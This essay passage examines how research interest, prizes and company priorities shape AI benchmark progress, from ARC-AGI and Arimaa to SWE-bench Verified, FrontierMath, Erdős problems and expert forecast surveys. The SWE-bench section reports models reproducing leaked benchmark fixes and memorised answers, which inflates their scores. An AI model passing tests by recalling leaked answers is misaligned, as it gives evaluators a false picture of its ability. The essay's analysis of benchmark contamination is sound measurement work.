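The 4,923 teams in the Kaggle contest seem to have mattered less. Tufa Labs won the preview in 2025, the mid-contest prize in June 2026 and the final, with 72.56%. Jack Cole of MindsAI, the record holder on the first benchmark, had advised its preview team. According to ARC Prize's description of the mid-contest winners, Tufa Labs credited its gains to better base models and the ability to process images. Hand-built tools had made the agent worse. The other two prizewinners also ran an open model that someone else had trained. Contestants' scores therefore rose largely because companies outside the contest released better models, and comparing scores before and after the contest would wrongly attribute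 those gains to it.

Fields Model finished 1.4 points behind Tufa Labs, so the contest again had a newcomer close to an established leader.

The benchmark may also have changed what the companies worked on. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and could have trained it on similar games. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, the model improved far less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. This fits targeted training but doesn't prove it. If targeted training is the explanation, the most important new entrants were a few companies that aren't included in the count of teams.

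### Arimaa

Arimaa shows what can happen when a prize attracts very few people. Omar Syed, a computer engineer, invented the game after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He wanted a game that people could play with an ordinary chess set but that would be hard for computers. A player moves up to four steps per turn, and stronger pieces can push and pull weaker ones. As a result, a typical position allows about 17,000 turns, compared with about 35 moves in chess.

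Syed offered about $10,000 to the first program that could beat three strong human players on ordinary hardware. The matches began in 2004, and the offer was to run until 2020. There was little competition among programs. David Fotland's program Bomb qualified to play the humans in each of the first five years and lost every time.

In 2015 David Wu's program Sharp won the Arimaa Challenge, taking seven of the nine games. Wu had been working on it since his 2011 undergraduate thesis. Sharp searched ahead much as chess programs had done for decades, skipping lines of play that could not affect its choice. Its main advantage was that it had learned from strong players' games how to rank the 17,000 possible turns, which let it ignore most of them. The design did not require a large laboratory or a neural network.

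The number of entrants explains almost nothing about when computers beat the best human players at Arimaa. The date had much more to do with Wu, a skilled programmer who worked on the problem for several years. With more people like Wu, computers would probably have won sooner, although they also got faster between 2004 and 2015. The standard they had to reach was rising too, because the game was new and its best human players were still learning.

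Wu's Arimaa win may have come only a few years before general methods made it easy. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, and a laboratory could probably have adapted it to Arimaa without much trouble. It is unclear whether anyone would have done so if Wu had not won.

### The DARPA Grand Challenge

The clearest case of fast progress with many entrants is a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert. In March 2004, DARPA offered $1 million for the fastest vehicle to complete a course of about 142 miles. Of the 106 teams that applied, 15 started and none finished. Carnegie Mellon University's vehicle went the furthest, a little over seven miles.

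DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race in October 2005. This time 195 teams applied and 23 started. Five vehicles completed the 132-mile course, and all but one of the 23 went further than the best vehicle of 2004. Stanford University's car won in 6 hours and 54 minutes.

Only 19 months separated the two races, so computing in general had little time to improve. This makes them the strongest before-and-after comparison of the three, although the routes differed and the distances are not exactly comparable. Stanford, which had not raced in 2004, won the prize. But Carnegie Mellon's two vehicles finished second and third, about 10 and 20 minutes behind and well inside the ten-hour limit, so Carnegie Mellon would have met the challenge that day even if Stanford had not entered.

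The extra applicants probably mattered less than the second attempt. Returning teams knew how their vehicles had failed, and everyone had another year and a half to test in the desert. If DARPA had attracted 195 teams in 2004 and never held another race, the result would probably have been more vehicles stuck in the first ten miles.

### Prizes that nobody won

Arimaa and the Grand Challenge are famous partly because somebody won. Prizes that produce no solution get less attention, and many lapse without anyone writing about them, so prizes seem to succeed more often than they do. If 20 sponsors offer prizes and five get a solution, but writers cover all five successes and only one failure, a reader will think that prizes work five times in six instead of one in four.

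Some prizes did not lead to a solution. The Ing Foundation in Taiwan offered more than $1 million for a Go program that could beat a strong human player, but the offer expired in 2000 without a winner. The best programs of the time were far below that level, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 16 years later with methods the prize had not helped create. The Loebner Prize, for a program that judges could not distinguish from a person in conversation, ran from 1991 until about 2019 and never paid out its top award. General-purpose chatbots overtook its entrants soon after.

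A prize can also look like a failure for years before it succeeds. Someone collecting cases in 2014 would have listed the Arimaa prize as unclaimed after ten years of contests, and the Grand Challenge looked hopeless for a year and a half. A fairer sample would start from announcements, such as every AI prize announced in a given year, and follow each for the same length of time whether or not anyone won. It would also record how many entrants beat a simple baseline.

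## General-purpose models and the benchmarks AI companies choose

Most of the gains in the later ARC-AGI contests came from models that companies outside the contest had trained for general use. Such a model can attempt almost any benchmark that someone connects it to. If somebody ran every new model on every benchmark, neglect would no longer delay solutions much, and forecasters could ignore research interest. But companies report results on only some benchmarks, work hard on a few of them and ignore many others.

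### Which benchmarks companies report

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded 231 benchmarks in the announcements of 139 models that 11 major developers released in 2025. Only one company's announcements included 146 of the benchmarks (63.2%), and 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single release. The most common benchmark, a set of problems from the American school maths contest AIME, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the tenth most common appeared in about a quarter.

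When only one company reports a benchmark, the record on it can easily be out of date. Suppose five companies each have the best model a fifth of the time. If only one of them reports the benchmark, the best model's score will be missing about 80% of the time, and the record will appear to stall whenever another company is ahead.

These figures probably overstate how much companies neglect benchmarks. Companies run many more tests than they advertise, and Baack and colleagues looked only at announcements, not the longer technical documents. More than a quarter of the benchmarks also dated from 2025, so one released that November had little time to appear in two announcements.

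Commercial interest seems to influence the choice. Companies had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models, and OpenAI alone used ten of its own. Criticism of a benchmark seems to matter less. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the benchmark's mentions in the 2025 announcements came after that report. (It was a new benchmark that year, so its mentions would probably have grown anyway.)

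### How a company aims at a benchmark

SWE-bench Verified shows what a company can do once it cares about a score. It has 500 bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given the report or request and the code as it stood at the time, writes a change, and succeeds if the change passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how software engineers checked 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and removed the faulty ones before OpenAI released the set in August 2024. In the data of Baack and colleagues, it was the seventh most popular benchmark in 2025 and the fourth most popular among closed models.

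The most direct way to raise a SWE-bench Verified score is to train on similar tasks. Public code projects contain many bug reports with human-written fixes and tests, so a company can collect thousands of practice tasks in the same format. These projects also contain the benchmark's answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. Gemini could do this for one task given only the task's ID.

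Companies can also build better tools around the model. A language model on its own only produces text, so developers give it software called a harness, or scaffold, that lets it search files, edit code, run tests and keep notes. A better harness can raise the score of an unchanged model, as it did on ARC-AGI-3.

A company can also raise a model's score by using more computing power and selecting among several attempts. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it reported 72.7% on SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per task, and 80.2% with a set-up that made several attempts, discarded those that broke existing tests and used a second model to pick the best of the rest.

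By early 2026 these methods had little room left to raise the score. The record had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks (about 82, or 16.4% of the benchmark), mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. If no model could solve the faulty tasks legitimately, the highest score would be about 83.6%, less than three points above the record.

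Some models can solve faulty tasks by remembering the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which accounted for 6.2 points of its score. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description never asked for, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew the parameter from the software's release notes. More training on public code could then raise the score without making the model better at programming.

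OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-bench Pro. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, scores on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, or about seven points a month, compared with one point a month on the old benchmark. Companies had shifted their attention to SWE-bench Pro, but their models also became better at programming over the same period, and nobody has separated the two causes. The switch may also have been strategic. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that leaked answers may inflate the scores of rival models, especially open-source ones, so OpenAI had something to gain from retiring the test.

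### How much a company's priorities matter

Scores on very different benchmarks tend to rise together, so researchers can combine them into one index of general ability. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) offers two explanations. Companies may work on each field separately, for example by buying training data for it, and make sure every release improves in all of them. Or the models may have some general ability that improves everything at once. A benchmark in a field that companies ignore should lag behind under the first explanation but improve anyway under the second.

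There is some evidence that models have general ability. They have improved at puzzles that Epoch drew from an undisclosed game, although developers are unlikely to have trained them on it. They also rebuild software almost as well in rare programming languages as in common ones.

Company priorities still affect which benchmarks a model does well on. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a general score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. In most generations, Anthropic's models have done better at software and worse at maths relative to their general scores.

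The effect is modest. Relative to their general scores, the two models differ by five points on software. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a general score of 162 about two months before Astra, so five points is roughly what the leading companies gain in a few months. This conversion is crude because a point may not mean the same thing on both scales. Both companies work hard on software and maths, so the comparison can't show how far behind a field would be if no company cared about it.

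### FrontierMath

Epoch intended FrontierMath to stay difficult for AI for a long time. When Epoch introduced it in November 2024, the leading models solved less than 2% of its problems. According to AI World, the mathematician Terence Tao expected the hardest problems to "resist AIs for several years." Epoch then added an even harder tier, Tier 4.

AI companies' models soon did better, but the scores depended on who ran the test. OpenAI announced a score of about 25% for its o3 model in December 2024, and Epoch AI got about 10% when it tested the released version a few months later. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives several possible reasons for such differences, including better supporting software, more computing power and a different selection of problems.

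By October 2025, AI models had together solved 57% of FrontierMath's main problems. More attempts with the same model added little to this total. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run had solved. ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the comparison that could search the web, solved 14 such problems in 16 runs. Access to a useful tool therefore mattered much more than repetition, as one would expect if repeated attempts fail for the same reasons.

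On FrontierMath Tier 4, the best score was 6.3% in 2025, according to AI World, and GPT-5 Pro then reached 13%. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38% for that model's successor. As late as spring 2026, Skuse's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* reported that Epoch expected FrontierMath to be saturated in a year or two, but in June Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected version.

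Part of that last jump came from the corrections. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% by solving 18 of the 48 private problems. About 30 of the 48 were probably sound, so if all 18 it solved were among those, it had already solved about 60% of the sound problems. The real progress between the two models may therefore have been closer to 28 points than 50.

GPT-6 Astra's score of 98% in September corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Epoch then declared Tier 4 saturated. Tier 4 had launched about 14 months earlier.

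OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with their solutions, while Epoch withheld the other 20. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 (18%) and 10 of the 20 (50%), the opposite of what we would expect if OpenAI had trained on the problems it could see. The 20 may have been easier for AI, though, which could hide a small benefit from access. The June scores are better evidence against such a benefit, because Anthropic's model, without this access, was 13 points ahead of OpenAI's.

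Interest in FrontierMath itself probably had little effect on when AI solved it. Interest in mathematics had more effect, since both companies wanted models that reason well. The same was true of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* reports that OpenAI reached gold-medal level with a general-purpose language model, whereas DeepMind had built its earlier AlphaGeometry specifically for mathematics.

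### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

In the months that followed, AI companies turned to unsolved problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI expanded these tests after its models had saturated its existing maths benchmarks. OpenAI published ten results in August 2026, and its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of finding them at roughly $2,000, based on what customers pay for its GPT-5.6 Sol model.

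The much larger release came on 6 October, when OpenAI published solutions or progress on 372 (9.3%) of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given an unreleased model. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. The average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time. Results on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, were among the few that needed a different procedure.

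The prompt was simple. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a line telling the model to resolve the problem and give a full solution even if the problem was "open". The newsletter also reports that the results included 90 problems from one list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics.

The experiment comes close to removing differences in interest, because the model attempted thousands of problems with nearly the same procedure. Differences in the outcome should then mostly reflect how difficult the problems were for that model. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI has not said which problems the model failed to solve. That list would help forecasters by showing where a strong model had tried and failed. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether an unsolved problem was among the 4,000 attempted.

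Interest still determined when some attempts took place. In September, OpenAI announced that the same model had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow with a $1 million prize. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that, by OpenAI's own account, the company applied the model and millions of dollars of computing power to such prize problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. The model may have been able to solve the Navier–Stokes problem for as long as it had existed.

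### Were the first open problems hard or neglected?

The problems of Paul Erdős offer the best evidence because their histories are well documented. Erdős scattered them over more than 1,000 papers, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collected them on a website he started in 2023. AI companies then realised that the list could serve as a benchmark, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

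Many of the problems were open mainly because nobody was looking at them. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported running Gemini on 700 problems that the website listed as open. It solved four and found forgotten published solutions to nine others. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price announced on Christmas morning in 2025 that GPT-5.2 had solved Problem 333, but within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in 1977.

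Price and Barreto had more success in January with Problem 728. They mainly relied on presenting a problem as easier than it was, because the model made little progress when told that nobody knew the answer. Price also asked new instances of the chatbot to check earlier solutions. Bloom was surprised that, until May, most new results came from hobbyists and undergraduates using publicly available models, even though OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several start-ups had also taken an interest. Since hobbyists and undergraduates could solve these problems, many of them were probably still open because few people had tried them.

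Bloom largely agrees. In their paper on FrontierMath Erdős, Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the Erdős problems AI solved were obscure, that human mathematicians had forgotten them until the website made them popular, and that the solutions were straightforward variations on known techniques. But they name three clear exceptions, including the unit distance conjecture that OpenAI disproved in May. All three were famous in their fields, and mathematicians had published many papers and partial results on them, so neglect cannot explain why they stayed open.

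According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the model that solved the unit distance problem was also a general-purpose one, which OpenAI was testing on a collection of Erdős problems. Someone had to choose that collection, but the problem got no special treatment after that.

A hard problem may be closer to a solution than it looks because people have already worked on it. OpenAI first said that the ten problems of August had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. It changed its wording after experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting solutions used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. In those two cases, researchers had already produced some of the ideas, which a record of the final solutions alone would not show.

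Bloom deliberately chose problems for FrontierMath Erdős that had not been neglected, and most had received a great deal of attention for decades. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 at $300 per problem attempted. Adamczewski and Bloom then spent much more, and the total reached five after over $220,000 of computing, compared with about $20,000 for the original run.

The extra attempts also show that the model's chance of success varied widely between problems. It disproved one conjecture in all six of its attempts and proved another in all four, but it solved none of 56 others in 172 attempts. If each of those 172 attempts had an independent 2% chance of success, the probability of no successes would have been only 3%. Spending more therefore helped with a few problems that the model was already close to solving, but had no visible effect on most.

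When a capable model is first tried on a list of problems that few people have worked through, it quickly solves the neglected ones, so its early success rate is a poor guide to how quickly it will solve the rest. People can also lose interest in problems as AI is used on them more. Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician who estimates that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he had stopped trying because there was no longer any point.

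### Pokémon

Testing a model on a game usually takes more preparation than testing it on a maths problem, because someone has to connect the model to the game. In Pokémon Red and Blue, a player explores a large map, trains creatures and wins eight badges before a final series of battles. Children finish the game, though it takes many hours.

In February 2025 Anthropic began streaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing Pokémon Red. Its staff had built the harness, which gave the model screenshots, some data from the game's memory, a tool for walking to a chosen spot and a place to keep notes. In the company's tests, the model had won three badges, while a model from a year earlier had failed to leave the house where the game begins.

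Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, using a software harness built by Joel Zhang, an engineer independent of Google. The harness gave the model a map of where the character could walk, and specialised helpers for finding routes and solving boulder-pushing puzzles. The first run took about 813 hours. After Zhang improved the harness, a second run took about 406.

Zhang warned viewers not to treat the runs as a comparison between Gemini and Claude, because the two models had different tools and information. Gemini may have got further because it was the better model or because it had more help. Its second run took half as long as its first, which suggests that the help made a large difference, although with only one run of each kind, the gap could be due to luck. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 also finished Pokémon Red in 2025, using another outside developer's software, and GPT-5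 needed roughly a third as many steps as o3.

Interest therefore had a large effect, since one person's spare-time project could decide whether a model finished the game. But the project took little effort compared with DeepMind's work on StarCraft II, and the models had not been trained specifically to play Pokémon. The runs of 2025 are also weak evidence of how much help a model of late 2026 would need. To find out, someone would have to run several current models with the same minimal harness, more than once each.

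Finishing a game once is also different from getting better at it with practice, as people do. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) described the evidence on whether AI can do the same as negative but "surprisingly patchy". Epoch has since built EBR-bench, in which a model plays a long, strategic board game repeatedly. As of August 2026, models played reasonably well from the start but improved little, if at all, with repetition. Results from one board game can't settle the question.

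### Choosing, building and paying for the test

Trying a general-purpose model on a benchmark takes little effort if the benchmark already exists in a convenient form. The scarce work is producing such benchmarks and running the expensive ones. Bloom started his list for his own convenience, and it largely determined which open problems AI companies and hobbyists tried first. Equally good problems that nobody has collected in one place may go untried for longer.

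Building a hard test now takes far more work than it did a few years ago. In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, the host says that developers spend millions of dollars on benchmarks that last a year or two. One recent benchmark, MirrorCode, asks a model to rebuild an existing program without seeing its code. Its main engineer, Tom Adamczewski, says that the work would have gone much faster with three engineers. When the podcast was recorded, before MirrorCode's release, models could already do many of the tasks that the team had expected to be hard. For a benchmark like this, whether an unsolved test exists at all depends on how much interest there is in building one.

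Money alone doesn't remove every bottleneck. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking, says many mathematicians can contribute to its collection of open maths problems at once, but the limit is finding suitable ideas. Each problem must be unsolved and interesting, with an answer a computer can check. Burnham also reviews every problem himself.

A small test can still be useful. At a staff meeting, Epoch's team laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models to find the step in the manual where each part is first used. The best models got about 40% right, and Epoch thinks people could do the task in well under half an hour. Nobody had trained a system for this task or offered a prize for solving it. If companies never run their new models on it, the best recorded score may stay at 40% long after AI could do better.

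Some benchmarks also cost too much to run often. Testing one model on the 68 problems of FrontierMath Erdős costs about $20,000 at the standard budget. Testing five new models every quarter would cost a university group about $400,000 a year, so the record on such a benchmark may lag behind what current models can do because nobody pays for new runs.

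## Expert surveys and forecasting contests

Since 2016, several groups have asked AI researchers when AI will reach particular milestones, and forecasting contests have let anyone answer similar questions. Many of the predicted dates have passed, so we can compare the forecasts with what happened. The surveys also differ in how they account for research interest. Researchers in the 2016 survey had to ignore whether anyone would try to reach a milestone, while some later surveys asked what somebody would actually do.

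### Three games in the 2016 survey

In May and June 2016, 352 researchers, 21% of those contacted, answered the first Expert Survey on Progress in AI. All had published at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) presents the main results, and AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives more detail.

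Each researcher forecast four of 32 milestones, chosen at random. Half estimated how many years it would take for each milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the chance that each would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

| Milestone | Median years to a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Combined forecast for a 50% chance | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
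| Angry Birds: play new levels better than the best humans | 2, 4 and 6 | 3 years | 39 |
| StarCraft II: win at least half of games against the best humans, using video of the screen | 2, 5 and 10 | 6 years | 24 |
| Atari: outperform professional game testers on all games | 5, 10 and 15 | 8.8 years | 38 |

Sources give either three or four years for Angry Birds because they combine the answers differently. Four years is the median answer from researchers who gave dates. Three years, the figure in the paper's table, is the survey's combined forecast. Grace and colleagues calculated it by fitting a probability curve to each person's three answers, averaging the curves from both halves of the sample, and finding when the average reached 50%. The difference hardly matters, since both dates passed by 2020 without a win.

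How the answers are combined matters more for Atari. The combined forecast falls in early 2025 and the median answer in 2026. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) took medians of the fitted curves' parameters and got late 2033 from the same survey. DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human baseline in all 57 standard games in March 2020, so the forecasts were 5 to 13 years too late, depending on the method.

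The combined forecast for the StarCraft II milestone was 2022. By then, AlphaStar had outranked 99.8% of ranked players but had not beaten the best, and DeepMind had moved on to other work. The milestone may well have been feasible by that date, but nobody completed the work needed to reach it.

The forecast for Angry Birds was the most clearly wrong. The researchers who gave probabilities put a 90% chance on the task being feasible within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026.

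### Half the researchers or half the money

Researchers in the 2016 survey also estimated how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade if the field had received half as much of a given input. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated the questions with a new sample.

| Change over the past decade | Median loss of progress, 2016 | Median loss of progress, 2022 |
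|---|---|---|
| Half as much researcher effort | 30% | 25% |
| Half as much funding | 40% | 35% |
| Half as much work on training data | 40% | 50% |
| Computing costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 50% | 60% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% | 50% |

These answers imply a value for the crowding exponent λ in the knowledge production function. If the speed of progress is proportional to R^λ, halving the number of researchers multiplies it by (1/2)^λ. A loss of 30% then means that (1/2)^λ = 0.7, so λ is about 0.51, and a loss of 25% gives 0.42. The earlier examples with λ = 0.5 therefore match what the typical researcher believed in 2016. (If past results also make new ones easier, slow progress early in the decade would slow the later years too, and the implied λ would be smaller.)

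If progress had been 30% slower with half the researchers, ten years of work would have achieved what actually took seven. At a steady pace, a benchmark that AI solved after ten years would have taken about 14.

The funding figure is higher than the researcher figure, probably because money pays for both salaries and computers. Only about 70 people answered each of the two questions in 2016, and the wording may have influenced them. The instructions on researcher effort gave 50% and 20% as example answers, and the median answer fell between them.

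A third survey, in October 2023, repeated the questions and had 2,778 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that respondents thought slower falls in computing costs would have slowed AI progress the most, and that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it the least. But more people than expected answered 0% or 100%, which suggests that some misunderstood the question.

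The questions in all three surveys were about AI research as a whole. Halving the number of people working on one benchmark could matter much less, because general progress would continue without them, or much more, if the benchmark had only two active teams. None of the questions separates these cases, so the answers support a moderate effect of effort on the field but are weak evidence about a neglected game.

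### From "feasible" to "achieved"

Zhang and colleagues ran a follow-up survey in 2019 and changed the wording to ask when each milestone would be "achieved and made public", so that anyone could check the answer later. Answers to the new question depend on research interest, because a milestone can be achieved only if somebody chooses to pursue it.

Forecasts for 13 of the 18 milestones that the two surveys shared moved earlier, even though the new definition is harder to meet, which alone should have moved them later. The forecast for Angry Birds did move later, from mid-2020 to late 2022, using the same averaging method for both surveys.

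If the change of wording caused the whole shift, researchers expected about two years between when a laboratory could beat the best Angry Birds players and when one did. But the 2019 respondents also had three more years of evidence, including the agents' heavy defeat in the 2017 contest. Some of the shift may also be noise, because each milestone received an average of 36.5 forecasts.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Angry Birds milestone may have been feasible by the time they wrote, but that no large organisation had put effort into it. Academic teams with little computing power had won the contest in most years. The contest's organisers, however, thought AI was not yet capable of reaching the milestone, because deep learning was poorly suited to the task when agents had only video to work from.

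Researchers also neglected milestones that needed far less work than Angry Birds. Language models had improved so much by 2022 that they could perhaps already write a good history essay, answer factual questions better than an expert, or read aloud like a voice actor, but Zhang and colleagues knew of nobody who had tested recent models on those exact tasks.

### Scoring the 2016 forecasts

In early 2023 Patrick Levermore of the think tank Rethink Priorities checked how accurate the 2016 forecasts had been. Levermore (2023) used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes:

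Brier score = (1/N) · Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)².

Here pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave milestone i, oᵢ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of milestones. A 90% forecast adds 0.01 to the sum if the milestone happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

The survey was then about 6.5 years old. Since "feasible" allowed a laboratory up to a year to do the work, Levermore compared the forecasts for 5.5 years with what anyone had publicly achieved after 6.5. The experts scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.26 (0.27 in the body of the article) if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every milestone 1.5 times sooner. Levermore concluded that the experts had done fairly well and that their timing was about right overall.

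The experts' score of 0.21 is not evidence that they knew which milestones would come first. Levermore judged that 10 of the 32 milestones (31%) had happened, and someone who gave every milestone a 31% chance would also have scored 0.21. Nobody could have known that percentage in 2016, however, so the experts deserve credit for forecasting the overall pace.

Grouping the milestones by forecast shows where the errors came from.

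| Forecast for 5.5 years, rounded down | Milestones | Happened | Contribution to the sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | 24 | 6 | 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

Most of the error came from six milestones that happened sooner than the experts thought likely, including transcribing speech as well as a person, writing simple Python programs and answering open-ended factual questions. Four milestones that the experts gave a 50% chance did not happen: Angry Birds, StarCraft II, learning half of the Atari games in 20 minutes of play, and folding laundry.

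AI therefore did better than expected at language and code, and worse at games and robotics, as Levermore also noticed. This would fit equally well if companies had moved their money from games to language models in those years, or if language was easier for the new methods than people had guessed. We can't tell these explanations apart from a list of outcomes.

#### Comparing "feasible" forecasts with achievements

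Levermore acknowledges that the survey asked what laboratories could do, while the score depends on what they did and disclosed. The extra year allows for the time the work takes only if a laboratory starts immediately. If a task was feasible but nobody attempted it, experts who said it was feasible are marked wrong.

Levermore's score for the Angry Birds forecast, for example, is the same whether the task was infeasible or merely neglected. The median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would reach the milestone within four years and a 90% chance within six. Levermore rounded down to the nearest stated probability, so the forecast for 5.5 years counts as 50% and adds 0.25 to the sum of squared errors either way. A straight line between the two dates would give 80%, which adds 0.64 if the milestone was out of reach and 0.04 if it was feasible but neglected.

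The judgment on Atari has a larger effect. Levermore counted that milestone as not achieved, while Zhang and colleagues counted it as achieved by Agent57. The question was about "all Atari games", and Agent57 played only 57 of several hundred. But researchers had drawn 50 of the 57 at random from a larger set, so a system that masters them can probably master most of the rest. Counting Atari as achieved raises the experts' score from 0.21 to 0.24, close to the score for always answering 50%.

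Levermore was 90% confident that the true number of achieved milestones was between 7 and 15. With the rounded forecasts, the score could be as low as 0.14 if seven had been achieved and as high as 0.34 if 15 had, depending on which outcomes changed. Uncertainty about the outcomes could therefore change the score by more than the gap between 0.21 and the scores for earlier or later forecasts.

The experts expected the Angry Birds result almost six years before the Atari one, but the two came in the opposite order. They may still have been right that Angry Birds was easier. DeepMind worked on Atari for years, while student teams worked on Angry Birds, and the instructions told the experts to ignore that difference. A forecaster predicting the actual dates would have needed to account for it.

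Experts have made larger errors since then. In the 2023 survey, their combined forecast was a 50% chance that AI would solve a long-standing open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem less than three years later. A rival's success had prompted the company to try, so interest affected the timing here too. But a model that could solve such a problem within days of trying was far more capable than the experts expected, so most of their error must have been about ability.

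### A bet on the 2017 Angry Birds contest

Metaculus is a website where people forecast future events and earn scores for accuracy. Its question *Will AI defeat human in the 2017 Angry Birds challenge?* (2016) drew forecasts from seventy people between October 2016 and June 2017. Their combined forecast was a 60% chance that AI would win, but it lost.

The forecast was reasonable, since the best agents had been gaining on the human players until 2016 and extending that trend suggested that AI would win soon. But the harder levels of 2017 made the trend irrelevant. A forecaster who watches only the teams and their scores can miss a change in the test, especially when its organizers want to keep it difficult.

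One wrong forecast at 60% is weak evidence about the forecasters' skill, because a well-calibrated group should be wrong on 40% of such questions. The question also set a much lower bar than the expert survey, since the human players were conference visitors instead of the world's best.

The contest's website cited the expert survey's forecast that AI would soon beat the best players as pressure to do better. A published forecast can therefore increase interest in the benchmark it describes, although in this case the effect was evidently too small to produce a win. A forecast could also reduce interest, if a laboratory reads that a problem will soon be solved and decides to work on something else.

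### The 2025 AI Digest survey

A more recent survey asked about benchmark scores instead of feasibility, which makes the answers easier to check. The website AI Digest ran it with the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, and collected answers from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the questions, and Epoch AI analysed the results a year later.

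Most participants came through social media and AI Digest's newsletter. Almost three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected AI to surpass people at every task by 2030. They were therefore less senior than the researchers in the earlier surveys and expected faster progress.

Participants forecast the best score that would be reached on each of five benchmarks by the end of 2025. They could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result.

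| Benchmark | Task | Score given to forecasters | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking-contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | Everyday tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
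| FrontierMath | Very hard maths problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

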